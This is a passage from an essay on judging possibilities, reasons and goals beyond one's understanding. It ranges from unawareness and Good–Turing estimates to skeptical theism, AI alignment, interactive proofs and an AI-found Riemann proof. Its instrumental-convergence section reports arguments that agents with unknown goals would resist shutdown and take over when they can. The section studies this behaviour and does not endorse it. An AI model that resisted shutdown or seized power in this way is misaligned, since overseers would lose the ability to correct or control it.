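Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states for two purposes. The states are the economist's descriptions of the world, so they specify whether the city forbids the driveway. But they are also supposed to be the homeowner's descriptions, which should not mention the regulations. One solution is to add states that represent only her view, in which "the city forbids the driveway" is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use several state spaces, some with richer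 vocabularies than others. The homeowner can then reason in a space that describes only the house and its price, while a city planner reasons in one that also describes the regulations. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard space and changes the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state.

These models show that unawareness is coherent, but none of them specifies how much credence a person should reserve for possibilities they have missed. An economist who has heard of the regulations can set up the larger space, but the homeowner cannot. She can still suspect that she has failed to foresee something. Dekel and colleagues consider such a suspicion quite plausible, and their conditions rule out only her knowing what it is.

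### When a new possibility comes to light

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, argue that when people think of a new possibility, they should take its credence from all the old ones, in proportion to the credence each already had. Suppose you think tonight's film is either a thriller, with a credence of 0.6, or a comedy, with a credence of 0.4. Then you realise it could be a drama, and you give this a credence of 0.25. You multiply each of the old credences by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which gives 0.45 for a thriller and 0.30 for a comedy and keeps the ratio between them at 3 to 2. The name fits because ordinary Bayesian learning would reverse the change. If you found out that the film was not a drama, you would divide both numbers by 0.75 and return to 0.6 and 0.4.

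The rule does not supply the 0.25. Karni and Vierø accept this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply anyone's starting credences either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show how to work out all the other credences if the results of different actions are independent, but somebody still has to provide the probability of the newly discovered result.

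Steele and Stefánsson object that learning of a possibility can also change the ratio. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair, though they might just be warm friends. Then someone points out that they could be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had not thought of this, and it explains why two people who are only friends would meet in secret. Your credences might shift from 0.6 for an affair and 0.4 for friendship to 0.2 and 0.8, and it would be strange to call this irrational.

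Defenders of the rule could say that you first became aware of the party, which left the ratio unchanged, and then learned something that changed it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since no further evidence arrived. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into two stages, but differently. In response to similar counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, he argues that people must revise the set of possibilities they are aware of before a rule can specify how their beliefs should extend to the new set.

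The ratio should presumably stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. But nobody can check this for a possibility they haven't thought of. Einstein's special theory of relativity, for example, changed the views nineteenth-century physicists had held about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light. So even Salmon's comparison of two stated theories, which avoids the catch-all, may not hold once someone has a new idea.

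In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to infer from people's choices how likely they think they are to discover things they cannot now imagine. For example, a traveller might pay up to $3 for insurance that pays $100 if the trip fails for a reason not on the usual list. Leaving aside risk aversion, the traveller is acting on a credence of about 0.03 in unlisted causes. Such a choice shows that people can have this kind of credence, but not that 0.03 is a good estimate.

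### Counting what nobody has seen

Sometimes people can make a good estimate. During the Second World War, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a formula for the probability of meeting something new, a story told in IMAGINARY's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula*. If an observer has made N sightings of animals, and N₁ of these were of species seen exactly once, then

P(the next sighting is of a new species) ≈ N₁ ÷ N

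If 40 of 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, unseen species should account for about 4% of future sightings.

This works because any one of the 1,000 sightings can be treated as if it came last. It would then have been new only if its species did not appear among the other 999, which is true of 40 sightings. The observer can therefore work out from the record how often a sighting would have been new.

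The formula estimates the unseen species' share of sightings, not how many such species there are. In a simulation in the University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a computer drew five sets of 100 random numbers between 1 and 1,000. The formula estimated that 86%, 96%, 92%, 84% and 90% of future draws would be new, when the real figure was between 90% and 91% each time. But estimates of how many different numbers there were in all, based on the same results, ranged from 575 to 2,450.

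The formula requires no knowledge of the missing species. "The next animal will be of a new species" is a kind of catch-all, but evidence can bear on it because it is clear what would make it true. For the same reason, the method also works for words that have not yet appeared in a text, one of the uses mentioned in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

The estimate requires that future sightings come from the same population as past ones. An observer who moves from a forest to the coast may find that far more than 4% of the animals are new. The observer must also be able to detect a new species when she encounters it. Suppose she identifies animals by ear, and any bats in the forest have calls too high for humans to hear. She would never record them, so her estimate would be 4% whether there were no bats or ten thousand. Her records are equally probable either way, so by Bayes'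 rule they cannot change her credence that there are bats.

A person who cannot hear bats can buy a bat detector, but a worm has no comparable way to extend its senses. If a worm could record everything it sensed, it would repeatedly list salt getting stronger, salt getting weaker and a few odours. After 1,000 entries, probably no kind of entry would have occurred only once, so the Good–Turing formula would put the chance of a new kind at 0 ÷ 1,000 = 0. This would be an excellent forecast of the worm's next entry, but it would not show whether the world contained things, such as calculus, that could never appear on the list. Similarly, a long period without surprises for scientists would be poor evidence that human concepts were complete.

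### Which unthought-of possibilities can have a probability

A probability for something nobody has thought of is easiest to justify when people would recognise it as new and have counted how often new things appear in that field. Unknown species and unlisted causes of insurance claims are examples. Where there is no exact count, a rougher record may be enough. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the probability of the catch-all for unlisted possibilities depends on how often a person has failed to foresee things before.

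Undiscovered scientific theories are a harder case. Stanford's history suggests that the catch-all often deserves a much higher probability than Lindley's ε, but nobody can sample theories the way they sample birds. Sterpetti and Bertolaso (2018), in *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives*, argue that such probabilities cannot be objective because we do not know the shape of the space of alternatives. A wide range of credences is probably the most anyone can defend, and it will be hard to update because the catch-all seldom implies anything definite about the next experiment.

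We cannot count past cases to estimate how likely it is that there are things no human could ever conceive, because every surprise in the history of science is one that somebody came to understand well enough to write down. Any credence that such things exist has to rest on general arguments, such as those about evolution or universal computers, and these do not give precise figures.

However, people can still give a probability to a claim about something inconceivable, and revise it with evidence, if the claim implies what they should observe. The blind villagers could not conceive of sight, but they could test the traveller's claim to have a further sense, because it implied that the traveller would keep answering correctly. They could not have tested the claim that "something else is going on" in this way, because it would have fitted any set of answers. Similarly, a weak chess player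 can expect a much stronger opponent to win by a plan the weak player has not thought of, because a win is easy to recognise and there is a record of earlier games.

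## Judging reasons and goals beyond one's grasp

A chess beginner who sees no point in a grandmaster's move would be foolish to conclude that it has none. Philosophers of religion disagree about whether people should be equally modest when they can see no reason for God to allow some terrible event. This is the most studied problem about judging a far greater mind's reasons, and one can follow the arguments without believing in God.

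### The fawn in the forest fire

In 1979, the American philosopher William Rowe asked his readers to imagine a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for five days before it dies. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, restates the argument he built on this case:

1. Some suffering is probably pointless, which means that God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing something just as bad.
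2. If God exists, no suffering is pointless.
3. So God probably does not exist.

Most of the dispute is about the first step. Rowe supports it by arguing that nobody can think of a good that would require the fawn to suffer for five days instead of four, or to suffer at all. This is a *noseeum inference*, from "I see no reason for this" to "there is probably no reason for this". The philosopher Stephen Wykstra took the name from a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

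Wykstra published a reply to Rowe in 1984. He argued that failing to see a reason is evidence that there is none only if you would probably have seen it had it existed. If you look into a garage and see no dog, you can conclude that there isn't one, but you can't rule out fleas just because you don't see any. He did not think people could expect to see God's reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, he compared the gap between God's mind and ours to the gap between a parent and a one-month-old infant, who has no idea why her parents let a doctor hurt her. Philosophers call this position *skeptical theism*.

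Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the chance of missing a reason. Suppose that your credence that there is a reason starts at 0.5, and that you would miss a real reason with probability m. If there is no reason, you are certain to see none. So

P(reason | none seen) = 0.5m ÷ (0.5m + 0.5) = m ÷ (1 + m)

If you start with a credence of 0.5 that a reason exists, and you would miss such a reason 95% of the time, failing to see one lowers your credence only to about 0.49. If you would miss it just 10% of the time, your credence falls to about 0.09. Wykstra thinks we are in the first position with respect to God, and Rowe thinks we are much closer to the second.

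Since m cannot be more than 1, the result can never be more than 0.5. Failing to see a reason may barely lower a belief in hidden reasons, but it never supports that belief. We trust the grandmaster because of the games she has won, and an equally baffling move by a beginner doesn't deserve the same trust. If the grandmaster's record gives us a credence of 0.99 that her move has a point, a 95% chance of missing the point leaves that credence at about 0.99.

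Some critics think Wykstra's condition is too strict. If a day-care centre reports that a child has slept at every nap time for three months, her parents can reasonably believe that she is asleep at nap time today, although they would have the same reports if today were an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes a revised condition that requires the evidence to have a probability below 0.5 if the belief is false. Perrine defends a condition of this kind in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*. For the fawn, the revised condition requires m to be below 0.5, so the argument is still about how often we would miss God's reasons.

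### Parents who stay at the bedside

Rowe accepts that God would know of goods that humans do not, but denies that God probably allows suffering for their sake. He argues that goods that justify suffering would presumably involve those who suffered, so people should be able to recognise them once they came about. Wykstra's supporters reply that wiser parents plan further ahead, so God's purposes may lie in the very distant future. Rowe answers that this is an extra religious claim that does not follow from the existence of a perfect being.

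Rowe also thinks the comparison with parents supports his side. A small child in hospital may not understand the treatment, but loving parents sit with her and comfort her. Many people have suffered horribly with no sense of any such comfort, and he remarks that God "has been on holiday for centuries". This is a good objection because it doesn't require anyone to understand the greater mind's reasons, just as the child can tell whether her parents are there without being able to judge the medicine. Skeptical theists reply that God may also have an unknown reason for staying silent. But if they said the same about every other sign of God's love that failed to appear, their hypothesis would soon predict nothing.

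The number of unexplained cases may matter too. If there were a 95% chance of missing the reason in each of 50 independent cases, the credence that all of them had reasons would fall from 0.5 to about 0.07. But the cases may not be independent. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that God does not exist, 0.25 in a God who lets people see his reasons half the time, and 0.25 in a God who always hides them. After ten unexplained cases, the more open God is almost ruled out and the total credence in God has dropped to about 0.33. More unexplained cases would leave it there, because they are what one would expect if God always hides his reasons. The result depends heavily on how much credence this hidden-reasons God deserved at the start, which is what Rowe and Wykstra disagree about.

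The philosopher William Alston avoided the comparison with parents because he thought it was too easy to criticise. He compared Rowe to someone who has never left a forest and concludes that nothing on Earth lies beyond it. Michael Bergmann developed this idea, arguing that we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are a representative sample of all the goods there are. He said the same of evils, and of the ways in which allowing an evil can be necessary for a good. Similarly, someone who has grown only habaneros should not generalise about all hot peppers, even if habaneros turn out to be typical.

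Bergmann claims only that we can't tell whether our sample is misleading. On this view, nobody can give m a value, and the credence that there is a reason could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Rowe's argument then fails to show that God probably doesn't exist, but a theist who started at 0.5 gains nothing either.

### Whether the humility spreads

If people are such poor judges of what is good overall, they may also be unable to judge what they should do. Suppose someone who believes in God sees a child drowning. She thinks God allows suffering only for a good reason, and that her failure to see the reason is no evidence that there isn't one. So it seems that if she walks away and the child drowns, the death will have been for the best.

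Some skeptical theists answer that everybody is in this position, because nobody knows all the distant effects of saving a life. Daniel Howard-Snyder adds that if our duties depend on facts we can't know, our doubt about them comes from our moral theory, not from skeptical theism, and if they depend only on facts we can know, skeptical theism creates no doubt. Bergmann suggests that our knowledge of good and evil may be a fair sample for deciding what humans should do, even if it is a poor one for deciding what God should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, skeptical theists have not developed this suggestion very far, and Sharon Street argues that it is less promising than it looks.

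These answers work fairly well for someone who only suspects that unknown goods exist. As far as she knows, the unknown effects of a rescue are as likely to be good as bad, and the child's life still counts in favour of it. They work less well for someone who is also sure that a greater mind would have prevented any pointless suffering. A better answer for her is that God may have a reason to leave the choice to people, rather than a reason for the child to drown, so she has no excuse for walking away. Similarly, a parent may let a child neglect her homework so that she learns responsibility, without thinking that a bad mark is good.

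Trust is harder to restore, because a mind that may have unknown reasons to allow suffering may also have unknown reasons to deceive. Skeptical theists can answer that people know the age of the Earth from rocks and not from God's word. But many religions hold that people know of an afterlife only because God has revealed it, and people cannot check that independently. The same problem would arise with any greater mind whose reasons people could not judge. They could rely on its word where they had checked similar statements before, but they would have much less evidence for trusting it about things only it could know.

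### Ants that give humans their goals

Skeptical theists at least assume that God wants what is good. People who built a greater mind might hope to choose its goals. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that they would not know what to ask for, even with a perfect method for making the machine obey. A superintelligent AI would have options that hardly fit human concepts. To illustrate this, he imagines that ants have aligned humans with ants' interests, and he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

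In four of the memoirs, the ants restrict the humans too much. In the first, the humans do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, and when a disease destroys the colonies they do not know what to do. In a later memoir, the humans study in their spare time and identify the fungus responsible, but they still carry out only the old tasks. In another, they may inform the ants but not act for them, as in proposals for an AI that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain infection. In the remaining memoir, the humans may act on their theories in ways that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony. The ants still forbid them to use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

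Another memoir shows what can happen with more freedom. The humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies, where some eat many ants before the humans spear them. The ants could never have thought of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In the usual stories about AI going wrong, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, people could have foreseen the disaster.

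Ants can understand neither an antifungal nor an anteater farm. If they forbid whatever they cannot understand, they lose the antifungal, but if they allow it, they may get the farm. They might do better to ask for a result, such as fewer dead ants, and let the humans decide how to achieve it. That would favour the antifungal, so Conitzer's case is weaker where the ants can say what outcome they want.

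His two remaining memoirs concern outcomes that they cannot describe. In one, the anthill is sacred and the humans may change anything else. They fill the galaxy with scientists who protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants stay on Earth, though they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. After some controversy, it decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that understood such things would have to be very different from ants. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain instead, it would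 be relying on its own idea of what is good for them.

Conitzer admits that the analogy is imperfect. Real ants could not bring any of this about, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would build an AI. Readers may also be too fond of a galaxy full of scientists, who are standing in for machines. He assumes that people will not enhance their own brains, and he allows that he may have missed some form of alignment that avoids all these problems. People also have an important advantage over ants, because they can suspect that some things are beyond their understanding. They could therefore ask for a Council and decide beforehand how it should work and which changes would need their consent.

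He suspects that many researchers who work on alignment really have a more modest AI in mind. It might be:

- smarter than people at everything, but not by much, so that people could still follow its decisions with effort and help. Conitzer doubts that human intelligence happens to be so near the limit.
- far better than people at some things, such as speed or engineering, but worse at others. He finds this more realistic.
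- an excellent imitator of people with little real understanding. He supposed that such systems might never make a true conceptual breakthrough, despite contributions like AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is harder to believe now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis.
- not superintelligent itself, but able to build something that is.
- intellectually far superior to people, but with no idea what it is like to be one.

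Methods that suit these systems could be very valuable, but Conitzer thinks they may be of little use with a mind as far above us as we are above ants.

Conitzer thinks much depends on *moral realism*, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If it is true, a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to discover those facts, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. If it is false, there are no such facts to discover. Even if it is true, the superintelligence would also have to care about what it discovered, and Bostrom has argued that a very intelligent mind could have almost any final goal. People might also dislike what it discovered. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

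### Values outside human experience

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that some of the things most worth having may lie outside human experience. Chimpanzees cannot know what it is like to have human ambitions or friendships, and humans may be just as unable to appreciate the lives greater minds could lead. He does not think this requires anyone to give up their present values. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. The pleasures of a sense you lack could therefore already be values for you.

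Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, objects that arguments of this kind leave posthuman life as an unintelligible idea "with no moral force". Nobody can pursue a value without some notion of what would promote it. But a person blind from birth can have a good reason to want sight without knowing what scarlet looks like, because sighted people can tell them that sight is worth having. So we could have a reason to seek an unknown value if we had evidence that it existed.

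The most obvious evidence would come from people who had lived both with and without the capability. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures in a similar way, by asking people who have experienced both. Suppose ten people have the same brain implant and all say their new experiences are better than anything they knew before. They would say this if the implant had let them appreciate something valuable, but also if it had only given them a craving. If both explanations make the reports equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the reports are not evidence for one over the other.

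Better evidence would come from people who started with different tastes and gained the new ability by different methods. If they still enjoyed their old pleasures and agreed about the new one, a craving would be a less likely explanation, since unrelated methods would probably not all produce the same craving. Until someone acquires such an ability, the best evidence is that children grow up to value things they could not appreciate before. This makes Bostrom's suggestion reasonable but supports it only weakly, because both the child and the adult are human.

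### Common means to unknown goals

Even if we could not grasp what a mind ultimately wanted, we might be able to predict some of the means it would use. Someone who wants to cure diseases and someone who wants to collect stamps can both use money, and both need to stay alive to pursue their goals. Bostrom argued in 2012 that the same means, including survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the *instrumental convergence* thesis.

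Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out what it takes to prove something like this about an agent whose final goals are completely unknown. He assumes that the agent gives every possible outcome a value, always chooses the action with the highest value on average, and expects to keep the same values. The observer's ignorance comes in through three further conditions:

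- Any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same values in a different order.
- The observer cannot rule out any assignment in advance.
- The agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent values no two of them equally. If it shuts down, one particular outcome follows. If it survives, it can bring about any of the ten, including that one, which it can get by doing nothing. There is a 0.9 chance that its favourite is one of the other nine, in which case it chooses to survive. Otherwise it is indifferent between surviving and shutting down, and Tarsney assumes it chooses at random. So the chance that it chooses to survive is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, although the observer knows nothing about what it wants. The same reasoning applies to free information, which the agent can always ignore.

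Resources can make the prediction even stronger. Suppose there are three outcomes, and with a little money an agent can give any one of them a 40% chance and the other two 30% each. With more money, it can raise the 40% to 60%. Every agent that is not indifferent between the outcomes will then prefer more money and take risks to get it. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 would accept almost a one-in-three chance of ending up with nothing, because 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4.

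Real choices are rarely this simple, because most ways of gaining power rule out some other option. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options for an agent with unknown goals. For example, if one path leads to either A or B and another to either C or D, the observer has no reason to expect the agent to choose one over the other.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same point to survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. *The Evolutionary Origin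 of Values* (2026) criticises the assumption that an intelligent agent has a single overriding goal, since an agent with many values has to compromise between them.

Tarsney's proofs allow for scruples because he assigns values to whole outcomes. A person who robs a bank gains money but can no longer be someone who has never robbed anyone. The proofs therefore cannot rank this choice, and Thorstad is right that they give us no reason to expect the robbery. But Thorstad knows that he has scruples, and people could not assume the same of an agent whose goals nobody could grasp.

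Thorstad also criticises an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares the states an agent can reach from different positions. They concluded that most agents would avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If, as one could reply, a sensible agent would regard all this sheep-counting as much the same, then we can't use the number of states to predict what the agent will do, as the original argument about shutdown did.

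This is the partition problem again, in which a credence depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. It doesn't affect Tarsney's basic result about survival, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, but it does affect the figure of 0.95, which depends on there being ten outcomes.

The problem is more serious when an agent can gain power only at people's expense. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power closes off very few options. Suppose an agent that took over the world could choose among nine outcomes and would give up only one, in which people stay in charge. An agent with unknown goals would then take over nine times out of ten. But an agent that left people in charge could presumably still influence what happened. If we counted nine outcomes it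 could bring about that way, the odds would be even. To choose between these counts, we would need to know which differences between outcomes the agent cared about, and so something about its goals.

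## How well weaker judges have assessed stronger performers

If people cannot work out what a greater mind wants, they will have to judge it mainly by what it does. Nobody has yet judged a mind as far above humans as humans are above worms. But psychologists have studied how well people judge others who are better at a task, and computer scientists have found ways for a weak judge to test a far stronger performer. Machines that surpass human experts at chess and mathematics also provide evidence.

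### Students who graded better students

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later they invited back the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter, and asked each to grade five other students' tests. The scores on those five tests had the same average and spread as the scores of all 84 students. The overall average was 13.3 correct answers and the bottom quarter's was only 9.2, so the students in the bottom quarter were mostly grading better work than their own.

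Kruger and Dunning compared each grader's marks with the real scores, using a correlation that is 1 when the two match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.66 for the strong graders and 0.37 for the weak ones. The strong graders were wrong by about 1.8 questions per test and the weak ones by about 3.5. So the weak graders could tell good work from bad, but not well.

The students then looked at their own tests again. Those in the bottom quarter had guessed that they did better than 61% of the class, but the real figure was about 10%. They did not lower this estimate after seeing better answers. The strong students had underestimated their rank, and they raised their estimates after seeing how the others had done.

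Kruger and Dunning argue that people need the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to give one. Suppose a grader knows the answers to six questions out of ten and marks other people's answers by whether they match her own. She will correctly give three marks to a weak student who gets three questions right, all among the six she knows, and makes different mistakes from hers. But she will give only six to an expert who gets all ten right, and ten to a student who makes the same four mistakes as she does.

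David Dunning and Jeremy Cone later found that people were better at identifying those who knew less than they did than at identifying those who knew more. They called this the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

The 1999 paper is better known for its findings on how people judge themselves, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect, and critics have objected to the statistics behind them. Scientific American points out that people in the bottom quarter, by definition, outperform only 12.5% of the others on average. Suppose all students guess that they did better than 65% of the class. The bottom quarter will then overestimate themselves by 52.5 points and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underestimate themselves by 22.5, even though neither group has more insight than the other. A statistical effect can therefore produce errors of different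 sizes at the two ends if nearly everyone also thinks they are above average, as the students in the 1999 paper did. Kruger and Dunning had argued that a purely statistical effect would produce errors of similar size.

This criticism doesn't affect the grading experiment, which compared marks with real scores and didn't depend on what the graders thought of themselves. But the experiment was small, with 36 graders and five tests each.

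The Psychologist describes experiments in which hundreds of students looked for words in a grid of letters, an artist's name hidden in his pictures, or mistakes in a text. The students judged their own performance far more accurately once they knew which solutions they had missed. A player who missed the word "stain" can see it in the grid as soon as someone points to it. But nobody told the weak graders which answers were right, and a better answer than their own could easily look like a mistake.

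### Testing an ability one lacks

A judge who knows less than the performer can sometimes set a test that doesn't depend on recognising good answers. In an *interactive proof*, a judge with limited powers questions a prover who may be lying and may have unlimited powers. The computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised an example in the 1980s.

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. Six points joined in a single ring are not isomorphic to six points joined in two separate triangles, although both graphs have six lines. For graphs with thousands of points, it can be much harder to tell whether they are isomorphic.

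Suppose that a prover says two large graphs are not isomorphic, and the judge has no idea whether this is true. The judge can test the claim as follows:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Rename its points at random and show the scrambled graph to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which of the two graphs it came from.

If the graphs really are different, the scrambled one matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover will always give the right answer. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other. No prover, however intelligent, can then do better than guess. A guesser would survive 20 rounds with a probability of

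(1/2)²⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,048,576

or less than one in a million.

The blind villagers tested the traveller in a similar way, but they had to assume that a traveller without sight could only guess. Here the judge can prove that a performer who cannot tell the graphs apart could only guess, provided that the coin toss stays secret. The judge also learns nothing about how the graphs differ, because each correct answer only repeats the result of a coin toss that the judge already knew.

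In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take it longer than the age of the universe. His proof uses a method for catching lies about enormous sums. Suppose a formula has 30 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the prover claims a total for its values over all the combinations. The judge cannot add up the values for more than a billion combinations, so the prover leaves the first variable open and gives the judge the sum over the other 29 as a polynomial, g(x). The claimed total should equal g(0) + g(1), which the judge can easily check.

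The judge then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value of g(r) in the same way, this time leaving the second variable open. If g(x) contains no power higher than x³, a false version can agree with the true one at no more than three values of x, so a prover who lied about the total will almost certainly have to lie about g(r) too. The same applies in each later round. After 30 rounds every variable has a definite value, and the judge can work out the formula once and expose the lie. If the judge does the arithmetic modulo a prime number larger than a billion and picks each random number from all the whole numbers below that prime, the chance of missing the lie is at most 30 × 3 ÷ 10⁹, or less than one in ten million.

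A judge can reliably test an ability far beyond their own if they can state the question exactly and check the last small step.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Weaker performers can also try to learn from a stronger one. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

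AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared these numbers between AlphaZero's preferred line of play and lines it rated as worse. They looked for simple combinations of the numbers that were consistently higher in the preferred line, or consistently lower if AlphaZero was avoiding something, and treated each as a possible concept. They then kept only the concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that had not already learned them, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They rejected 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for them about as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games.

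Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

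Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black would chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance left Black's king less safe. In one continuation, White could then sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed put, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster had missed this idea but called it "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

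Another lesson failed to teach the grandmaster how to use extra space on the board while having fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because Black could keep the extra material by moving a rook. AlphaZero evaluated that rook as badly placed.

With only four players, the study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange moves, not because they understood the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time, but they cannot rule it out.

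The researchers discarded any concept they could not teach to a weaker program, so a concept that no weaker player could learn was unlikely to reach the grandmasters. The study is good evidence that some of a superhuman player's ideas are within human reach, but it can't show what proportion are.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Chess players can measure AlphaZero's strength by its results, but mathematicians have to find out whether a proof is correct. When Alpöge released the 17-million-line Riemann proof, it took about a day to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it met four conditions:

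- The statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in number theory had already vetted this short statement.
- The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step of the proof is valid, according to several independently written proof checkers.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

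According to Hindustan Times, Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed logical rules, quite unlike the AI that found the proof, and people have written versions of it in several programming languages. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. So people who could not follow the AI's proof could still be almost certain that its conclusion was true.

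They had been much worse at predicting that AI would find a proof. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the forecast on Metaculus was the 2040s as recently as July, and still 2035 just before the announcement. When someone asked Claude itself for the chance that a proof would appear within 40 days, it estimated 0.05%.

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, so they wanted more than confirmation from the proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, they expected to spend months studying it for insights into how it works. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he meant to do his best to understand the argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude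 proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he based his description of the parts Claude worked out on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense".

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a much shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines, which also passed independent checks. Someone reading eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, could finish it in about 26 days, compared with about 16 years for the original. A shorter proof is not necessarily clearer, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, says that Sernau's team also produced a more readable version with about 300,000 lines.

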